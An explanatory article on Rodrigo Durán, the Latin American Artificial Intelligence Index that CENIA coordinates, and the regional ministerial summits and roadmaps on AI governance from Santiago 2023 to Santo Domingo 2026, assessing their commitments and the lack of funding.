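# Rodrigo Durán on regional AI governance and the Latin American ministerial summits

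## Who Rodrigo Durán is and what the Latin American AI index measures

Rodrigo Durán manages Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA), a non-profit research centre, and directs the Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA), a yearly comparison of how well the countries of Latin America and the Caribbean can develop, use and govern AI. Ministers from the region have held summits on AI governance since October 2023. Durán does not speak for any government, and the ministers' declarations do not name him, but the index scores countries on much of what the summits discuss. He has called under his own name for regional collaboration, regulation that suits local conditions and money to carry out national plans.

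### Career and offices

Durán holds a Chilean degree in business and economics (*ingeniería comercial*) and a master's in economics and public policy, both from the Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez. Before joining CENIA he was chief of staff to Chile's first undersecretary of science, according to his Frankfurt Book Fair biography. In early 2023 he was CENIA's outreach director, a job the Inter-American Development Bank describes as handling relations with public bodies across the region and running projects to explain and promote AI.

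His titles since then overlap a little. *Un esquema que ofrezca certeza jurídica* (Durán, 2026), a July column for the Chilean broadcaster TVN, lists him as "manager / executive director" of CENIA. In November, he signed *La región ya tiene planes de inteligencia artificial, ahora necesita recursos* (Durán, 2026) as executive director of ILIA and manager of CENIA.

Neither title makes Durán the director of CENIA. Álvaro Soto, the founding director, held that post until 2026, when Pablo Barceló, previously a principal investigator at the centre, succeeded him. Zecchetto (2026) set out Barceló's plans at the end of October in *Los planes del nuevo director del Cenia*. According to the United Nations Economic Commission for Latin America and the Caribbean (ECLAC) programme for the launch of the 2025 index, Soto opened the event as director of CENIA, and Durán then presented the findings as director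 of ILIA.

A CENIA publication counts as Durán's own statement only where he signed it. He and Soto signed the foreword to CENIA's *ILIA 2024* (2024). They called for a firm commitment of resources and for countries to work together on everything from data collection and advanced training to infrastructure and "the regulation of AI with local relevance". That endorses regulation in general terms but doesn't specify what the rules should contain. Durán called for resources again in a November 2026 column, whose title translates as "The region already has artificial intelligence plans, now it needs resources".

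### CENIA and its regional language model

CENIA began with a group of researchers prompted by Chile's 2021 national AI policy. CENIA's *Inteligencia Artificial en Chile y América Latina* (2025) describes the centre as a private non-profit corporation with the country's main universities as founding partners. It does research, technology transfer and outreach. ILIA is part of the outreach work, which helps explain why an outreach director came to run it.

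CENIA is a private centre, but ANID, the Chilean state's research funding agency, finances it, as CENIA (2023) stated when it announced the index. The centre also sells AI services and seeks partnerships to stay solvent.

One of those partnerships supports Latam-GPT, a large language model that CENIA is developing for the region's languages and circumstances. According to TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026), about 60 institutions from 15 countries have taken part, and the model draws on more than 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of Spanish and Portuguese text. Microsoft is contributing US$250,000 in cloud computing credits, and the first phase runs until February 2027.

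### Why the region got its own index

When CENIA announced ILIA in January 2023, Durán argued that countries without indicators of their own performance could not take advantage of AI. BID argued that because AI investment, discoveries and debate cluster in the northern hemisphere, the usual way of thinking about AI does not reflect Latin American conditions. It also said that nobody had good information on the state of AI in the region.

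Global AI indices already existed. In a report on AI trends in the region, ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, lists three beside ILIA: Stanford University's, Oxford Insights' index of government readiness and the International Monetary Fund's index of preparedness. ILIA was presented as a study of the region from inside. The foreword to the first edition, CENIA's *Índice Latinoamericano de Inteligencia Artificial* (2023), describes it as a public study by working groups across the region. In *Indice Latinoamericano de IA*, Durán Rojas (2023) said the aim was to measure and compare countries' relative performance while taking account of their material, social and cultural context. His slides credit teams in 12 countries, five multilateral bodies and several companies, including Google and Amazon's cloud business.

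The 2024 and 2025 editions of the index each cover 19 countries. ECLAC's *Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA) 2025* (2026) explains that the first edition set a baseline by measuring the conditions for AI, the second turned towards adoption, and the third gave most weight to adoption and human capital. The newest edition came out on 20 October 2026. TeleSemana's *ILIA 2026* (2026) reports that it covers 20 countries, with Trinidad and Tobago among the additions, and compares them with Germany, Spain, Estonia, Portugal and Singapore.

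| Edition | Countries | Main emphasis or addition |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 12 | Baseline of the conditions for AI |
| 2024 | 19 | More indicators; progress in adoption |
| 2025 | 19 | Adoption and human capital |
| 2026 | 20 | Affordability of paid AI tools; five comparison countries from outside the region |

The list of indicators has changed over time, so a country's rise or fall between editions may partly reflect a change in what the index counts. Rankings within a single year are safer to use than changes in one country's score over several years.

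### From indicators to a country score

ILIA has three dimensions. The first, enabling factors, covers what a country needs before it can do much with AI, such as connectivity, computing power, data and trained people. The second covers research, development and adoption, including both scientific output and use by companies. In *Índice Latinoamericano de Inteligencia Artificial 2025*, Soto, Durán and colleagues divide the third, governance, into vision and institutions, international links, and regulation.

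There are more than 100 sub-indicators below these, according to ECLAC's *Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index ILIA 2025* (2025). They come in different units (a percentage of households, a number of publications, whether a law exists), and four steps turn them into one number per country.

1. The teams gather the raw figures for each country.
2. They convert each figure to a common scale, a step that statisticians call normalisation. A common formula is 100 × (x − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest), where x is the country's figure and the other two are the ends of the range. Where the range comes from the countries themselves, a country can lose points merely because another has improved.
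3. They estimate missing values, which matters most for small countries with thin statistics.
4. They weight the results and add them up, first into components, then into sub-dimensions, then into the three dimensions and finally into the total.

*Índice Latinoamericano de Inteligencia Artificial (ILIA) 2025* (Soto, Durán and colleagues, 2026) documents its sources, normalisation, estimates and weights in an annex to the country sheets.

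A large improvement in one policy area can add little to a country's total score. In its 2025 figures for the data part of the enabling factors, CENIA reports that Guatemala gained 28.25 points on data governance, meaning the rules and institutions around data. If every level of the index had three equally weighted parts, that gain would add about 9.4 points to Guatemala's data score, 3.1 to its enabling factors score and 1 to its national total. ILIA's real weights may not be equal. In the 2026 ranking, Guatemala was still among the countries with fewer than 35 points.

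The governance dimension is at a higher level of the index, so changes there affect the total more. On the same simple weights, a country that went from zero to full marks on regulation would gain 33 points in governance and 11 in the total. About 10 points separated third-placed Uruguay from fourth-placed Colombia in 2026. A government that wants to rank higher therefore has some reason to legislate, though how much it deserves the higher rank depends on whether the legislation has any effect.

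### What a governance score leaves out

This is the main weakness of the method. A research team can establish fairly quickly that a country has a strategy or a law. Finding out whether officials apply it and whether anyone is better off takes much longer, and rarely produces a number comparable across 20 countries.

In the 2025 edition, for example, 18 of the 19 countries scored above 60 on cybersecurity, which ILIA counts under governance. These scores reflect cybercrime laws and rules for critical infrastructure more than any capacity to enforce them. Yet CENIA calls cybersecurity one of the weakest components of the region's AI ecosystem, because most countries lack the institutions and specialists to deal with attacks. CENIA also warns of "symbolic compliance," where governments make global commitments that never reach domestic policy. This warning is highly relevant to the region's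 ministerial declarations.

National strategies have the same problem. In 2026, 17 of the 20 countries (85%) had one, but only Brazil and Colombia, not first-place Chile, had a budget for theirs, according to both TeleSemana and El Español's *Chile lidera la inteligencia artificial en América Latina* (2026).

ILIA measures practice as well as written policy. The missing budgets are one of its findings, and some of its indicators describe practice directly. For example, 27.6% of large companies in the region had adopted AI, compared with 12.8% of medium-sized and 6.8% of small ones. Its reliance on written policy is a problem mainly in governance, where evidence of practice is scarce, and the problem gets worse when someone quotes the ranking without the accompanying text.

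### A Chilean index with Chile at the top

*Chile lidera por cuarto año índice latinoamericano de IA* (Corvalán, 2026) reports that Chile has come first in all four editions of the index. In 2026 it scored 71.4, ahead of Brazil with 68.4 and Uruguay with 67. Colombia scored 56.8, followed by Costa Rica and Argentina at about 56. A Chilean centre coordinates the index, and the Chilean state helps pay for it.

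Crude favouritism is unlikely for several reasons. Four people from CENIA and three ECLAC officials coordinated the 2025 edition, and a Mexican organisation, Centro México Digital, also took part. The European Union supported the work through its digital alliance with the region. Outsiders can check the calculation using the published annex. The findings are also often unflattering to Chile, which trails the European and Asian comparison countries in infrastructure, research and adoption. ECLAC's involvement does not guarantee impartiality, however. The volume with the annex carries the usual notice that the opinions are the authors' own and may differ from those of the United Nations, and it did not go through editorial review.

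The ranking still depends on judgements about which indicators to include and how to weight them, and Chile's lead of three points is small enough that other reasonable weights might reverse it. Brazil holds 92% of the region's computing capacity for AI, so an index based mostly on computing power would presumably put Brazil first, while one that rewards balance across many indicators favours Chile. Neither approach is wrong, but they measure different things, and Chile leads Latin America in AI only by the second.

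CENIA also has a stake in some of the policies that ILIA discusses. The 2026 edition treats the lack of specific rules on text and data mining (the automated analysis of large bodies of text, which is needed to train a language model) as an obstacle to building models locally. The example given at the launch was CENIA's own model, Latam-GPT, whose developers got less data because they had to obtain it through individual agreements. In his July column, Durán discussed a broad exception for such mining that the Chilean government had proposed. He argued that the practice does not endanger privacy, because miners already have lawful access to the texts, and that legal certainty could help Chile attract investment. He may well be right, but the centre he manages would benefit from the exception.

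### The UNESCO Recommendation and risk-based regulation

The summits built on the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which UNESCO's member states adopted in November 2021. It calls for governments to protect human rights and dignity when they develop or use AI, and to ensure transparency and human oversight. The Recommendation is not binding, so governments face no penalty for ignoring it, and any legal force has to come from national law.

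To help governments apply it, UNESCO designed the Readiness Assessment Methodology, a long set of questions about a country's laws, society, economy, education and technical infrastructure. The answers form the basis of a national report with recommendations. Unlike ILIA, the methodology does not rank countries, so it is more useful for identifying what a government should fix than for comparing a country with its neighbours.

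Risk-based regulation is one way to write the binding rules that the Recommendation lacks. It sets stricter rules for uses of AI that could do more harm. A spam filter might face no special duties, a system that screens job applicants might need testing and human supervision, and the law might ban a few uses outright. The European Union's AI Act is the best-known example. This approach spares harmless uses most of the paperwork, but legislators have to sort uses into categories in advance, which is difficult because a general-purpose model can serve thousands of uses at once.

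According to Ferraro (2026), in *Rodrigo Durán, gerente de Cenia*, Durán said in September that AI is not a "risk in itself" and that the threat comes from people using it irresponsibly. That view is consistent with rules that target uses of AI, but it does not amount to support for any particular law.

CAF, the Development Bank of Latin America and the Caribbean, and UNESCO support the ministerial summits, which took place in this order:

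- Santiago, Chile, 23–24 October 2023: ministers adopted the Santiago Declaration.
- Cartagena, Colombia, August 2024: ministers met between the Santiago and Montevideo summits.
- Montevideo, Uruguay, 3–4 October 2024: ministers adopted the Montevideo Declaration and a roadmap for 2024–2025.
- Santo Domingo, Dominican Republic, 2026: ministers adopted a roadmap for 2026–2027.

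## The Santiago ministerial summit of October 2023

Latin America's first ministerial summit on the ethics of AI took place in Santiago on 23 and 24 October 2023. Chile's science ministry convened it with UNESCO and CAF. The foreign ministry helped prepare it and provided the venue. Science minister Aisén Etcheverry led the negotiations between governments, and foreign minister Alberto van Klaveren opened the proceedings.

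Ministers negotiated the Santiago Declaration at the summit. Durán spoke at a public forum that ran alongside the summit and included researchers, companies, members of parliament and civil society groups.

### Who attended and who signed

Twenty countries signed the Declaration on the second day at La Moneda, Chile's presidential palace. InvestChile's *Chile leads regional initiative on ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2023) and Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Chile liderará iniciativa de gobernanza de Inteligencia Artificial en América Latina* (2023) give the same list: Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Cuba, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Honduras, Jamaica, Mexico, Paraguay, Peru, Saint Lucia, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Suriname, Uruguay and Venezuela. The other 13 of the region's 33 countries did not sign, including Bolivia, Panama and most of the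 English-speaking Caribbean.

Attendance figures vary more. The opening-day release from the science ministry (MinCiencia), carried by Mediabanco (2023), lists 18 countries, all of those above except Cuba and Ecuador. *Traspaso de Gobierno*, the ministry's handover report at the end of the 2022–2026 government, gives 24. Inria Chile (2023), the Chilean centre of a French computing research institute, reported more than 30. The higher figures may include countries that took part in the forum without signing anything. The Declaration has no list of signatories, so the figure of 20 comes from Chilean accounts published at the time.

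### An earlier declaration by researchers

Part of the wording of the summit's *Declaración de Santiago* (2023) came from AI researchers. The footnotes to the declaration of the summit (Cumbre Ministerial y de Altas Autoridades de América Latina y el Caribe) cite UN resolutions, the UNESCO Recommendation and a declaration made in Montevideo on 10 March 2023. According to Mediabanco, more than 100 specialists signed the March declaration at Khipu, a Latin American AI meeting. No government signed it, though it has the same name as the declaration that ministers adopted in Montevideo in October 2024.

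The researchers' opening line, quoted in El Dipló's *Automatización y dependencia* (2023), described both the productive potential of AI and the risks of its unreflective growth. Fundación Vía Libre (2023), an Argentine digital rights group, reported that the researchers wanted governments and companies to assess and reduce risks as a basic part of introducing AI. The researchers also raised AI's effects on jobs.

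The ministers took two ideas from the researchers. People in the region should take part in research and development, not merely supply raw data or label it by hand, and AI should respect cultural differences without reinforcing stereotypes or deepening inequality. The ministers left out the researchers' bluntest line, that technology has no social value if it simplifies tasks for a few people while putting the dignity of many others at high risk. A government could cite that line to reject a particular system, but the ministers' text contains no comparable test.

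### What the ministers proclaimed

The Santiago Declaration has 14 introductory paragraphs, 11 numbered points and a short list of decisions. In the first point, on national policy, ministers proclaimed that states must anticipate the opportunities and risks of AI and promote AI policies, plans and strategies, along with effective national institutions. In doing so, countries are to take account of the UNESCO Recommendation and its two tools, the Readiness Assessment Methodology and the Ethical Impact Assessment, which examines a particular AI system. The text does not specify when they should do this or whether anyone will check.

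Point 2, on regulation, is cautiously worded. The signatories agreed to begin analysing whether they need to draft and adopt new legal frameworks. Before any law could follow, governments would have to finish the analysis and conclude that new rules were necessary. The analysis should weigh *ex ante* regulation, which applies before a system has caused harm, against the promotion of a regional innovation ecosystem. Ministers listed more than a dozen principles to consider, including proportionality and human oversight, but did not say who would carry out the analysis, by what date, or how to choose when regulation and innovation conflict.

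The countries set out what they agreed to do about regulation in point 2 of the Declaration. The introductory paragraphs give the reasons for the agreement, and one of them can leave a stronger impression because the ministers stress the demand for policy measures and legal norms that respect human rights. Radio Nuevo Mundo summarised the Declaration as underlining the need to draft and adopt such norms.

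Three other points deal with dependence on technology from abroad:

- **Coordinated positions (point 8).** Countries should be able to benefit from coordinated positions on the future of AI, with a view to autonomy and independence in their decisions about it. Ministers did not promise to coordinate on any particular issue.
- **Home-grown solutions (point 9).** Ministers called it indispensable to secure the conditions for responsible innovation and to make progress on "endogenous" solutions, meaning ones developed within the region.
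- **Shared computing (point 11).** They called it advisable to promote collaboration and the shared use of infrastructure and computing capacity.

The last of these responds to a severe shortage. In 2022 the region had less than 2% of the world's supercomputing capacity, according to MinCiencia, and a few countries held most of that. Sharing makes sense for governments that cannot each afford a large machine, but the Declaration doesn't specify who would buy the first one.

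CENIA's language model, Latam-GPT, is probably the best later example of what ministers meant by an endogenous solution. MinCiencia traces it to a technical proposal that CENIA made in 2023. In April 2025, the ministry, CENIA and CAF signed an agreement to develop it. The ministry said it backed the proposal because it fit Chile's national AI policy, so the project is consistent with the Declaration but not a result of it.

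The remaining points cover education, inclusion and gender equality, the effects of AI on workers, investment, evidence, and the quality and exchange of data. On evidence, ministers called for more knowledge and more detailed metrics on how AI affects society. An index like ILIA supplies some of this, but its indicators measure countries' capacity for AI more than AI's effects on people.

### The Working Group

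The Declaration ends with more concrete decisions. Ministers approved a Working Group "with a view to" an intergovernmental AI council for Latin America and the Caribbean. They chose Chile to lead the group and asked it to call a meeting in the first half of 2024. Each country also committed to naming a contact person, which is the closest the document comes to a verifiable obligation.

The ministers did not create a council in Santiago, although the ministry had announced in its opening-day release that one "will be created" as a result of the meeting. They decided only to consider asking UNESCO and CAF to continue assisting the group for two years. MinCiencia later described the Declaration as a mandate for a permanent regional body, but the word "permanent" does not appear in it.

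The group outlasted its first year, and in the *Declaración de Montevideo* (2024), ministers highlighted its importance in building a regional approach. The fate of the proposed council is covered with the later summits.

### A common voice without a common position

The Declaration is not legally binding. CEDIA's *Regional Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a catalogue entry from Ecuador's academic network, classes the forum as "politically-binding", which can only mean that governments risk embarrassment if they ignore what they signed. Ministers committed no money. They referred to risk throughout the text but did not sort uses of AI by risk, as risk-based regulation would require, so a company could not tell from it whether its product faced any new duty.

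Etcheverry presented the summit as a way for Latin America to be heard on AI governance. The United Nations was due to present a proposal on the subject by December 2023, she said, and the region had not previously been part of such conversations, so arriving as a bloc would be "historic". In the Declaration, ministers likewise warned that developing countries had been absent or poorly represented in the global governance of technology. This is a good argument, especially for the smallest signatories. Saint Lucia can hardly send specialists to every international negotiation on AI, and a shared position may be its only way to have any influence.

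The vagueness was also useful, because a stricter text would presumably have had fewer signatures. Delegations negotiated on the afternoon of 23 October and signed the next day, and Cuba, El Salvador, Brazil and Argentina were unlikely to agree on a list of prohibited uses in that time.

A delegate who took the Declaration to a UN meeting could ask for the region to have a say and cite principles that UNESCO's members had already accepted, but would have no agreed regional position on which uses to ban, who should pay when a system causes harm, or what foreign developers owe to the countries whose data they use. Those are the questions on which a regional bloc might have made a difference.

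Another objection is that the ministers signed a voluntary commitment a day after the ministry's own release cited UNESCO's view that governments urgently needed to move beyond voluntary commitments on AI. CENIA later warned about "symbolic compliance" with global commitments, a concern that could apply equally to regional ones.

The new group also overlapped with existing regional meetings, leaving small governments with two sets to attend. MinCiencia justified the group by saying that the region had no high-level body devoted to the ethics of AI. That was accurate, but ministers already met on digital policy more generally through eLAC, a regional agenda for which ECLAC acts as secretariat. The next eLAC conference was due in Santiago in 2024, and it produced a separate Santiago Declaration that November.

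The 2023 text is easier to defend as the Working Group's founding document than as a statement about regulation. Twenty governments now had a group in which to settle the questions they had left open, though its value depended on the work that followed.

### What the experts consulted for ILIA had asked for

Ten weeks before the summit, CENIA had published a more demanding set of proposals. Chapter F of the first ILIA, *Futuro de la Inteligencia Artificial en Latinoamérica*, reports on focus groups with experts from Argentina, Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Mexico and Uruguay. Separate groups discussed education, health, citizen participation, climate and biodiversity, automation, and academic research. Each group considered an optimistic and a pessimistic future for its subject and what would lead to each.

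The chapter summarises what the focus group participants said, so its conclusions are not Durán's personal views. The conclusions also don't represent public opinion in the region, because the organisers chose the participants for their expertise. Focus groups are good at bringing out concerns and arguments but cannot show how common those are.

The experts wanted urgent regulation of AI, or at least of the critical sectors it could affect. They thought the region should learn from the Global North's rules without imitating them. The reason, according to the group on citizen participation, was that pressure from large companies and from rules made in developed countries could lead Latin America to adopt laws that do not fit its societies. The participants called this "technological and regulatory colonialism" and proposed closer regional cooperation and stronger institutions to counter it.

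Ministers shared much of this diagnosis, including the concern for autonomy and local conditions, but they agreed to far less than the experts proposed. The experts wanted regulation soon, while the ministers asked for an analysis of whether they needed it. The experts also proposed a multilateral institution to coordinate and finance research on regional problems and encourage thinking about regulation suited to each country. The ministers set up a group to work towards a council and gave it no budget. The experts wanted priority investment in computing that would not leave the region dependent on corporations from the Global North, but the ministers recommended sharing computing resources.

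Some of that gap is unavoidable, because experts in a focus group do not have to find the money or get a bill through a parliament. Their advice to regulate quickly also conflicts with their advice to suit laws to local conditions. Writing such laws takes time and specialists, so a country in a hurry will be tempted to copy a foreign one. Countries in the region could ease the problem by sharing the drafting, but the Declaration contains no plan for that.

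### What CENIA and Durán contributed

ECLAC's *Artificial Intelligence Can Contribute to Transforming Development Models in Latin America* (2023) describes the launch of the first edition of CENIA's index, the ILIA, at ECLAC's Santiago headquarters in August, two months before the summit. Etcheverry spoke at the launch, and CAF and UNESCO had supported the study. CENIA did not convene the summit, however, and there is no sign that it took part in the negotiations.

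The opening sentence of ECLAC's account of the launch reappears almost word for word in the second paragraph of the Declaration. According to both texts, AI can help make the region's development models "more productive, inclusive and sustainable", but this will take reflection, strategic vision, regulation and coordination. ECLAC attributed this view to the authorities and specialists at the launch as a group. The ministers' drafters probably reused the sentence, or both texts had a common source, so the overlap does not show that anyone at CENIA wrote part of the Declaration.

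Chile's government used the index more directly. In its opening-day release, the science ministry cited Chile's first place in ILIA as confirmation of the country's regional leadership, and said the forum would strengthen that position. The next day the other countries chose Chile to lead the Working Group. Chile had organised the meeting and would have been the natural choice anyway, but its government was supporting its claim to lead with a ranking from a centre it helps to fund.

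At the August launch, Durán himself spoke about cooperation, saying that no country had everything considered essential in the index and that each could both learn from the others and teach them. Because countries with better enabling factors also tended to perform better overall, he argued that governments and international organisations should concentrate on those factors. The advice is sensible, but a correlation across 12 countries is weak support for it, because richer countries are likely to have both better connectivity and more AI research, whether or not one causes the other.

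At the October forum, Durán joined a panel on Chile's experience of putting AI into practice. Inria Chile reports that he agreed with its chief executive, Nayat Sánchez-Pi, who had called for a personal data law and for international collaboration to restore trust. He said that public officials tend to regulate when they face distrust, and that the problem is that "the legislator does not fully understand what he is regulating".

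Durán supported regulation as long as legislators did it well, calling it important for reducing uncertainty and for giving AI trust and social legitimacy. His example was the European Union, whose AI Act, then still under negotiation, built on a legislative history that Chile did not yet have. He wanted Chile to speed up so that it would be ready when citizens demanded rules for AI, and he connected that work with data protection and cybersecurity.

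The experts in chapter F stressed the urgency of regulating, while Durán, who also wanted faster progress, stressed the competence needed to do it. His praise for Europe does not conflict with their warning against imitation, since he admired the groundwork behind the European law and did not propose that Chile adopt its provisions. His remarks survive mostly in Inria Chile's paraphrase, so little should be read into the exact wording. They concerned only Chile, and there is no known public comment by Durán on the Santiago Declaration, the Working Group or the proposed council.

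## The Montevideo summit of 2024 and the regional roadmaps

After the Santiago summit, the contact persons in the Working Group chose a first set of joint actions for countries. Ministers approved these as the Roadmap for 2024–2025 at their second summit, in Montevideo on 3 and 4 October 2024. Shortly before the summit, Durán and Soto had called on the region's leaders to make funded agreements. The Roadmap and its successor give some idea of how far governments went towards doing so.

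### What ministers decided in Montevideo

The *Declaration of Montevideo* (2024) does not list the countries that adopted it. According to Diario Digital's *Soluciones digitales éticas liderarán el encuentro regional* (2024), 20 countries took part and unanimously chose the Dominican Republic to host the third summit. Twenty countries had also signed in Santiago, though not necessarily the same 20. The Declaration names no individual participants either, so it does not show whether Durán attended.

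Representatives of 17 countries had already met in Cartagena, Colombia, on 8 and 9 August. In the *Declaración de Cartagena de Indias* (2024), they looked ahead to the Montevideo summit and its Roadmap, and promised mainly to exchange knowledge and seek coordinated positions in international forums. The 17 included Panama, Guyana and Curaçao, which had not signed in Santiago. Mexico had signed there but was not among the 17.

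The ministers in Montevideo stressed each country's power to set AI policy according to its own interests and priorities, but added that regional and global governance still mattered. They agreed that AI governance should reflect the region's social, economic and cultural conditions. They also wanted every country to complete UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology, so that the region would have a common diagnosis. They did not settle whether countries need new legal frameworks for AI, a question they had raised in Santiago.

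The ministers made firmer decisions about organisation. They agreed to meet every year to check progress on the Roadmap. Uruguay took over the Working Group from Chile, and UNESCO and CAF offered to continue as its technical secretariat. Ministers also told the group to draft its own terms of reference, which suggests it had worked for a year without any.

### The first Roadmap

The *Roadmap for Ethical Artificial Intelligence for Latin America and the Caribbean 2024-2025* (2024) contains 11 "products" under five priorities.

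| Priority | Number of products | One of them |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and regulation | 3 | A method for designing AI rules and supervising compliance, suited to the region's governments |
| Skills and the future of work | 2 | Workshops to help government leaders decide when to use AI |
| Protection of vulnerable groups | 2 | A regional study of racism and discrimination in AI used for public security |
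| Environment, sustainability and climate change | 2 | A study of the water, electricity and greenhouse gas emissions that AI accounts for |
| Infrastructure | 2 | A study of demand for high-performance computing and of ways to finance and share it |

The region's governments and the Working Group are jointly responsible for all 11 products, with technical and financial help from UNESCO and CAF. The products are due within 12 months, around October 2025, except for a set of recommendations on governing the data used to train algorithms, which the drafters expected to take longer. No product has an individual owner or deadline. The drafters left the subgroups, timeline and intermediate milestones for countries to agree on later.

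Nine of the 11 products are mainly documents: four studies and five guides, frameworks or methods. The other two are the workshops and a subgroup on disinformation. This is modest, but about as much as a group with no budget could hope to finish in a year. A ministry with no AI specialists might get more use from a tested method for drafting regulation than from another statement of principles, and UNESCO and CAF were to help any country that wanted to apply the method. A survey of existing AI rules across the region was meant to inform later talks. With the survey, someone became responsible for the first part of the legal analysis that ministers had called for in Santiago but had not assigned to anyone.

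The drafters cite CENIA's work by name at one point in the text. They justify the infrastructure priority with the first edition of ILIA, which reported the region's poor results on investment and cloud computing and its lack of computing centres. The index therefore informed the ministers' diagnosis, but the citation does not show that CENIA helped choose the actions.

CENIA had a more direct role in a different intergovernmental group, whose name is easily confused with that of the Working Group ministers had set up in Santiago. ECLAC's *Grupo de trabajo sobre Inteligencia Artificial* (2024) lists the centre and Chile's science ministry among the coordinators of the AI working group of eLAC, the region's broader digital agenda. That group discussed how to design AI policy and was due to end with the eLAC conference in late 2024.

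### Santo Domingo and the missing council

Ministers had agreed to meet every year, but they next met almost 21 months later, in Santo Domingo on 25 and 26 June 2026. The deadline for the first Roadmap had passed about eight months earlier. SciDev.Net's *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap* (2026) reports that delegates from more than 20 countries attended the Santo Domingo meeting.

The Roadmap for 2026–2027 keeps the same five priorities and the same 12-month horizon. According to the OECD's *Santo Domingo Declaration* (2026), a summary of what ministers adopted, they presented it as a transition from planning to implementation. The planned outputs include:

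- a playbook for responding quickly to disinformation incidents;
- an open online course on taking gender into account in AI policy;
- a regional standard for data infrastructure;
- studies and workshops on technological infrastructure and on data sandboxes, which are controlled settings for trying out new uses of data.

Some of these are more practical than earlier ones. An official can take a course or follow a playbook, and a common data standard could make it easier for countries to share data if they adopt it. Plans for shared computing have progressed much less. In 2023 ministers called it advisable, in 2024 they asked for a study of it, and in 2026 they agreed on more studies and workshops. The OECD's list of outputs includes neither a shared machine nor money to buy one.

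The most prominent new body is the Regional Group of Specialists in Disinformation and Artificial Intelligence, which will bring together technical specialists, academics and representatives of international organisations to monitor disinformation, gather evidence and develop tools for a coordinated response. The first Roadmap had already called for a similar subgroup of national institutions to combat AI-amplified disinformation, especially around elections. If that subgroup did its work, the new group can build on it; otherwise, ministers have largely repeated an earlier announcement.

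The group also can't expect to solve the problem of false information with a detector. Luciana Benotti, who works on language models at the National University of Córdoba in Argentina, told SciDev.Net that there is no mathematical way to distinguish true from false information in the output of generative models, and she is right that no general test for truth exists. The group will probably do more good by establishing who is spreading a false story and helping election authorities answer it quickly.

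There is no sign that the intergovernmental AI council ministers envisaged in 2023 exists. It does not appear in the Montevideo Declaration or in the OECD summary of the Santo Domingo text. Ministers instead made the Working Group, which was supposed to prepare the council, the permanent body for coordinating and monitoring the Roadmap. The group has in effect taken the council's place, though no one announced that the original plan was over.

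The Working Group spares governments the expense of a new institution and the years it might take to negotiate its powers, but it is weaker than a council with its own staff and budget could have been. Its leadership has so far gone to whichever country hosted the last summit, and DiarioDigitalRD's *República Dominicana liderará agenda regional de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that the Dominican Republic will preside over it in 2026–2027. Continuity therefore depends heavily on UNESCO and CAF.

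In Montevideo, ministers had described the Roadmap as a way to strengthen the region's "digital sovereignty". Federico Lecumberry, a professor of machine learning at Uruguay's University of the Republic, pointed out to SciDev.Net that the Santo Domingo agreement does not contain the word "sovereignty". He welcomed the new Roadmap, including its work on disinformation, but thought the concept mattered because it implies using knowledge generated by and for the region. One missing word is weak evidence of a change in policy, though it is consistent with the lack of progress on computing, where sovereignty would cost the most.

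### What the first Roadmap delivered

Ministers in Santo Domingo praised the first Roadmap for enabling progress on regional instruments to strengthen AI governance. The OECD summary does not identify the instruments, so the praise is hard to check against the 11 products.

The readiness assessments are a better measure, since the ministers in Montevideo had wanted one from every country. Globethics' *Una gobernanza de la IA justa, soberana e inclusiva* (2026), a position paper by civil society and academic groups, lists eight countries and territories that had published theirs since April 2025: Antigua and Barbuda, Colombia, Cuba, Curaçao, Ecuador, Jamaica, Paraguay and Peru. Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic, Mexico and Uruguay had already completed theirs. The total of 14 is real progress, and it includes places with few specialists. The Roadmap explains only part of that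 progress, because UNESCO was promoting the assessments anyway. The assessments are also only diagnoses, which a government can publish and then ignore.

Gisselle Burbano, who heads UNESCO's work on AI ethics in Latin America, told SciDev.Net that the main indicator of success is how many countries turn their commitments into concrete public policies, and that the number of documents matters less. The first Roadmap consisted mostly of documents, so it could have met every deadline without meeting this stricter standard.

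### Durán's argument for cooperation and money

At the launch of the first ILIA in August 2023, Durán presented cooperation largely as countries learning from one another. In the foreword to CENIA's report for the 2024 edition, he and Soto went further, writing that the region urgently needed national and regional agreements to promote comprehensive and coherent AI policies, along with regulation suited to local conditions. They called for resources to back these agreements.

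In Montevideo, ministers partly achieved this by reaching a regional agreement and commissioning a method for writing rules that fit the region's circumstances. The foreword probably had no influence on either, since governments were already referring to the Roadmap in August. But no government pledged money in the Declaration, and the financial help was to come from UNESCO and CAF.

By the end of 2025 Durán was putting more weight on practical steps. *Inteligencia artificial en América Latina y el Caribe* (Durán Rojas, 2025), a set of slides from December, covers the speed of recent progress in AI, then a diagnosis of the region, and then "concrete actions". The slides end with a scheme to teach workers to use generative AI. The scheme launched on 12 August 2025, and by 10 November people had opened 70,000 accounts, completed 49,000 courses and passed 18,000.

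Those are good numbers for three months, but they measure take-up, not whether the training makes people better at their jobs. The Durán Rojas slides list performance at work among the subjects the scheme's researchers will study. The scheme would fit under the Roadmap's priority on skills, and one country can run a project like this without waiting for the others.

The title of Durán's November 2026 column in *Diario Financiero*, a Chilean business newspaper, most bluntly states the argument that the region already has "plans" and now needs resources. It does not specify whether the plans are national strategies, the ministers' Roadmaps or both, or whether the resources should come from governments, companies or development banks.

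The latest ILIA supports him on national strategies, since it found budgets for only two of them. TeleSemana's *¿Sabías de la paradoja de la IA en América Latina?* (2026), a podcast about the index, presents this lack of budgets and gaps in the law as the paradox of AI in the region. Governments have now adopted two Roadmaps, but neither the first nor the OECD's account of the second includes a sum that any government has promised to spend.

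### How far the investment figures support him

ILIA's 2025 edition, which the Globethics paper cites, found that Latin America and the Caribbean received 1.12% of the world's AI investment. The region produces roughly 6% or 7% of the world's GDP, so it would receive about six times as much if AI investment were proportional to GDP.

The gap between the region's share of AI investment and its share of GDP is large, but it supports Durán's argument less than it seems to. Most other regions also fall well short of their share of GDP because a few American companies attract so much of the world's AI investment. Much of that investment comes from private investors seeking a profit. A government could fully fund its AI strategy and barely change the region's 1.12% share, because a strategy mostly pays for things like training, public data and oversight. The missing budgets are better evidence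 that the plans need resources.

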